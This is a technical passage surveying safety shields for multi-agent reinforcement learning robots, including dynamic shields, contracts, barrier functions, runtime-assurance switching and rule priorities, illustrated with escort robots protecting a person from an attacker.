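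*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) gives each robot a small software shield that solves the game only for the next k steps. When robots come close, their software shields merge into one that covers their joint actions, and when they move apart, it splits again. This saves computation while the robots are spread out. If they all gather in one place, their software shields merge into a single central one. Escorts stay close to P for the whole run, so the method would save them very little computation.

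In simulations with known dynamics, shielded teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions. With 12 agents in one of the tasks, an unshielded policy that was penalised for collisions during training averaged 38.2 collisions. When the shields relied on a learned model, the safety rate, apparently the share of steps without a collision, was only "above 90%". The learned model may not be the only cause of the drop, because Xiao and colleagues also removed the agents' brake action for that test.

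A limit of k steps also weakens the guarantee, unless the robots can always come to a safe stop within k steps. A state counts as safe if the team can avoid a violation for k steps, even if one is certain at step k + 1. Corsi and colleagues note that software shields with such a limited look-ahead ensure safety only up to that horizon.

### Contracts between robots

Adalat and colleagues keep a separate software shield on each robot but let it rely on what the other robots will do. A contract gives every robot a local rule, and the local rules together must imply the team's rule. For the escorts 1.4 m apart, the contract could give E1 right of way by requiring E2 to hold still. E1 may then move or hold still, and both combinations are safe. The contract rules out the third safe combination, in which E2 moves and E1 holds still.

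Relying on each other could easily become circular, with each robot's safety depending on a promise that in turn depends on the other's. The method avoids this by checking the whole contract at once. A program combines the team's model with one automaton per local rule and computes a winning region as before, except that a state stays in the region only if the program can give each robot a non-empty list of actions such that *every* combination from the lists keeps the team in the region. If the starting state remains in the region, the program certifies the contract and gives each robot its own list. As long as each robot chooses from its list, the team stays in the winning region and keeps its rule, without the robots having to coordinate their choices.

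In one test, which resembles escorts holding a position for each other, two robots stand on plates that keep doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it arrives. Without a contract, a robot on a plate might leave at any time, so the runner is never allowed to enter. A contract that commits the other two to staying on their plates allows the runner to cross.

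The program searched for contracts before training, examining up to 12,001 in one benchmark and certifying up to 390 in another. During training, a selection method tried certified contracts in turn and favoured those that earned the most reward, switching only between runs. In three of the six benchmarks, no software shield built from independent lists could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, the contracts earned more reward than independent lists and nearly as much as a central controller with a central software shield.

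The benchmarks had only two or three controlled robots, though, and the method does not remove the exponential growth, because the program still has to search the joint state space before the run. Contracts remove the need for a central controller during the run. Each robot must also be able to work out its current list from its own observations. E1's list depends on where E2 is, so E1 has to see E2 or hear from it.

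### Barrier functions

Robots usually receive continuous commands, such as a speed and a direction, so there is no list of actions to filter. A barrier function restricts the commands directly. It is a function h of the robots' state that is at least 0 in the safe set, just like an STL predicate. Srinivasan and Coogan require the command to satisfy a condition whose simplest form is

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

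where κ is a positive constant. The closer h is to 0, the more slowly it may fall. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the robots never leave the safe set.

For the escorts, let h = d − 1, where d is the distance between E1 and E2 in metres. With κ = 1 per second, the escorts may approach each other at up to 1.83 m/s when they are 2.83 m apart, but only at 0.12 m/s when they are 1.12 m apart. In the example run, h falls from 1.83 m at 2 s to 0.12 m at 3 s. The barrier would have kept h at 0.67 m or more at 3 s, and would allow the recorded movement only if κ were at least 2.7 per second. A barrier function therefore slows the robots well before they reach the 1 m limit, while a minimally intervening software shield intervenes only at the last safe moment.

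The condition is linear in the command, so a standard quadratic program solver can find a suitable command quickly. Srinivasan and Coogan choose the smallest command that meets all the conditions. To protect a learned policy, an engineer would instead choose the command closest to the policy's own. Keeping robots separated takes one condition per pair, so the number of conditions grows far more slowly with team size than the size of a joint game does.

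The method works only if the command directly affects how fast h changes. If the escorts receive accelerations instead of speeds, d − 1 does not work as h, but the braking rule does, because it includes the closing speed. The guarantee holds only while some command meets all the conditions at once.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplest design lets the policy control the robots until danger is near, then switches to a trusted controller, which can be as simple as braking. Engineers need to prove only that the trusted controller is safe, but how well the design works depends mostly on when it switches.

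A common approach is to simulate the policy for a short time and switch to a backup controller if the simulation breaks a rule. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with a three-state example that this can fail. The policy moves the system into a state that is still safe but from which either controller leads to a violation. A longer simulation does not solve the problem in general, because the path to the violation can always be longer than the simulation.

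The shield must instead switch to the trusted controller at the edge of the recoverable set, a set of safe states that the robots never leave once that controller takes over. If the controller brakes both robots, the braking rule describes this set. The policy may act as long as its next state is recoverable. This is safe but can be too cautious, since the policy might have returned from an unrecoverable state on its own.

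Miller and colleagues therefore trained the switch by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for violations so large that an optimal switch must be safe if a safe one exists. In their setup, the penalty was nearly 1,500 times the largest single-step reward. The trained switch caused no violations in their tests. It used the untrusted controller more than the look-ahead methods did in most scenarios, but a look-ahead method used that controller more in a scenario with a leader and four followers. The safety proof applies only to an optimal switch, which training may not find. They chose a safe version by testing, so the evidence for its safety has the same limits as any set of rollouts.

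Braking is a poor fallback for escorts. If E1 stops 2 m ahead of P and P walks on at 1 m/s, P is within 1 m of it after one second. A better fallback is to hold formation at P's speed or to stop P as well, although neither restores cover.

### When separation and cover clash

At 3 s in the example, the escorts are 1.12 m apart just as they restore cover, only 0.12 m above the separation limit of 1 m. Being this close is useful because if two escorts are at most 1.5 m apart and the line from H to P passes between them, one of them is always within 0.75 m of the line, whichever way H moves. Escorts can meet both distance limits by staying between 1 m and 1.5 m apart.

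Cover alone did not require this. If E1 had stayed 2 m ahead of P, E2 would have restored cover with the same 0.25 m margin, and the escorts would have been 2.12 m apart. A software shield for both rules could permit either movement.

Corsi and colleagues describe how to combine rules in this way. A program first computes a software shield for each rule. In every state, it keeps only the actions that every shield permits. This can leave some states with no actions, so the program removes those states and every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has an action. They tested the method on a single robot that discovered obstacles as it moved. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch.

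Removing dead ends also restricts what the team may do long before a clash. Suppose P stands still, both escorts are 2 m in front of it, and H comes within 6 m from directly behind. An escort must drive about 3 m to get around P without coming within 1 m of it. At 2 m/s this takes 1.5 seconds, so the team cannot keep both the separation rule and the one-second limit for cover. If the escorts were instead on opposite sides of P, each 2 m away, one of them could cover any direction within about 0.7 seconds. If H may appear from anywhere, the software shield therefore has to stop the escorts from gathering on one side before H is in sight.

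If the team does get into such a state, someone must have decided beforehand which rule gives way.

**Hard priorities.** The software shield enforces the most important rule first, then applies the next one only to the actions that remain. Putting cover first causes a problem here because the formula counts any escort within 0.75 m of P as cover against all directions. Such an escort is also within 0.75 m of every line that ends at P. In the situation above, an escort could "restore" cover in 0.63 seconds by driving up to P from the front while H attacks from behind. A better order for the example is separation from P, then cover, then separation between the escorts. Cover ranks above separation between the escorts because a light knock between two slow robots is less serious than leaving P exposed, unless it disables one of them.

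**Least violation.** Srinivasan and Coogan let the solver relax some conditions, with a weighted penalty for each rule it violates. Suppose the escorts are 1.1 m apart and a barrier with κ = 1 lets them approach each other at up to 0.1 m/s, but they must close at 0.7 m/s to restore cover in time. If separation has nine times the weight of cover and nothing else matters, the penalty is lowest at 0.16 m/s. If this continued, the escorts could end up 6 cm inside the separation limit, and cover would still come too late. Such compromises suit rules worth keeping approximately, such as a preferred distance, but a hard priority is better when late cover is worthless.

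In this design, the robot must reach its goal, even if it has to break safety rules to do so. In one example, the goal lies inside two forbidden regions, and the weights determine which of them the robot crosses. For robots near people, the safety rules should normally take priority over reaching the goal.

Some conflicts can be resolved without breaking any rule. Srinivasan and Coogan describe two robots that must reach different places while staying in contact. In a corridor with poor reception, they have to move closer together, so one must retreat from its goal. A controller that requires constant progress from both robots then has no valid command. Requiring only that their combined progress increase allows one robot to retreat temporarily.

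**Recovery deadlines.** The cover rule's one-second delay gives the escorts time to deal with separation first. This deadline makes the rule a safety property, so the ordinary game can enforce it. The automaton must count the time left, which takes about 20 extra states at 20 steps a second. For continuous commands, Srinivasan and Coogan use a finite-time barrier function, which drives a negative h back to 0 within a known time. In its simplest form, h must rise by at least γ metres per second, so recovery takes at most |h|/γ seconds. At 2 s the escorts are 0.66 m too far from the line, so meeting the one-second limit requires a γ of at least 0.66.

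Without a deadline, "cover eventually returns" is a liveness property. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a software shield that enforces such properties by making useful actions more likely. An operator can raise or lower the urgency during the run. The method sets no time limit, so it is better suited to recharging a battery than to restoring cover.

### When no safe action exists

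Sometimes the winning region is empty or does not include the starting state. The program detects this before the run, and the engineer then has to change the rules, the team or the assumptions.

A team that starts inside the winning region can leave it during a run only if something happens that the model does not include, such as an escort skidding or H running faster than 3 m/s. The software shields of Adalat and colleagues and Corsi and colleagues are undefined outside the states they protect, so an engineer has to specify what happens there. The priorities above determine this as long as some rule can still be kept. If H gets within 0.25 m of P, the only useful response left is to get P away. No position then satisfies both separation and cover, because an escort 1 m from P is more than 0.75 m from every point between H and P.

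### What the guarantee depends on

A software shield's guarantee applies only to its model. According to Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most existing methods assume that engineers know the dynamics that matter for safety, which is rarely true. Estimating these dynamics from data can break the guarantee. If an escort's brakes work in all of 100 trials, the best single estimate of their failure rate is 0, and a shield built on that estimate would treat failure as impossible, even though the true rate could be as high as 3%.

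The method, designed for a single agent, replaces each estimated probability with a set of values that contains the true one with high confidence. The software shield uses the worst value in each set and keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit by tracking how much of that limit remains. With little data, the sets are large and the software shield is very cautious. It permits more actions as the data grow. The guarantee holds only under the conditions in which the data were gathered.

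Sensing matters just as much, because a software shield with the wrong positions checks the wrong state. Corsi and colleagues treat everything their robot cannot see as unsafe, and they switch to a new software shield only once the robot is in a state that the new shield protects. This works when the hazards are walls, but escorts that assumed a possible attacker around every unseen corner might never start moving.

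The threat assumptions involve a similar choice. If the model lets H move at any speed, the winning region for the cover rule is probably empty, but if it limits H to 3 m/s, the guarantee does not apply to a faster attacker.

A monitor can detect when such assumptions fail by checking H's speed, the age of each position report and whether the robots brake as hard as the model assumes. With contracts, it can also check whether each robot follows its local rule. If E2 moves when the contract requires it to hold still, E1's list of permitted actions is no longer safe, and E1 has to switch to its fallback at once.

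The monitor should also check the team's actual rules, preferably with measurements that the software shield does not use. Otherwise a single faulty sensor could both cause a collision and prevent the monitor from detecting it. Logging the shield's interventions is also useful, because a policy that needs correcting every few seconds is depending on the shield to follow the rules. A shield that enforces separation and cover may satisfy both rules by never letting P leave, and only a monitor that checks for arrival would detect this.
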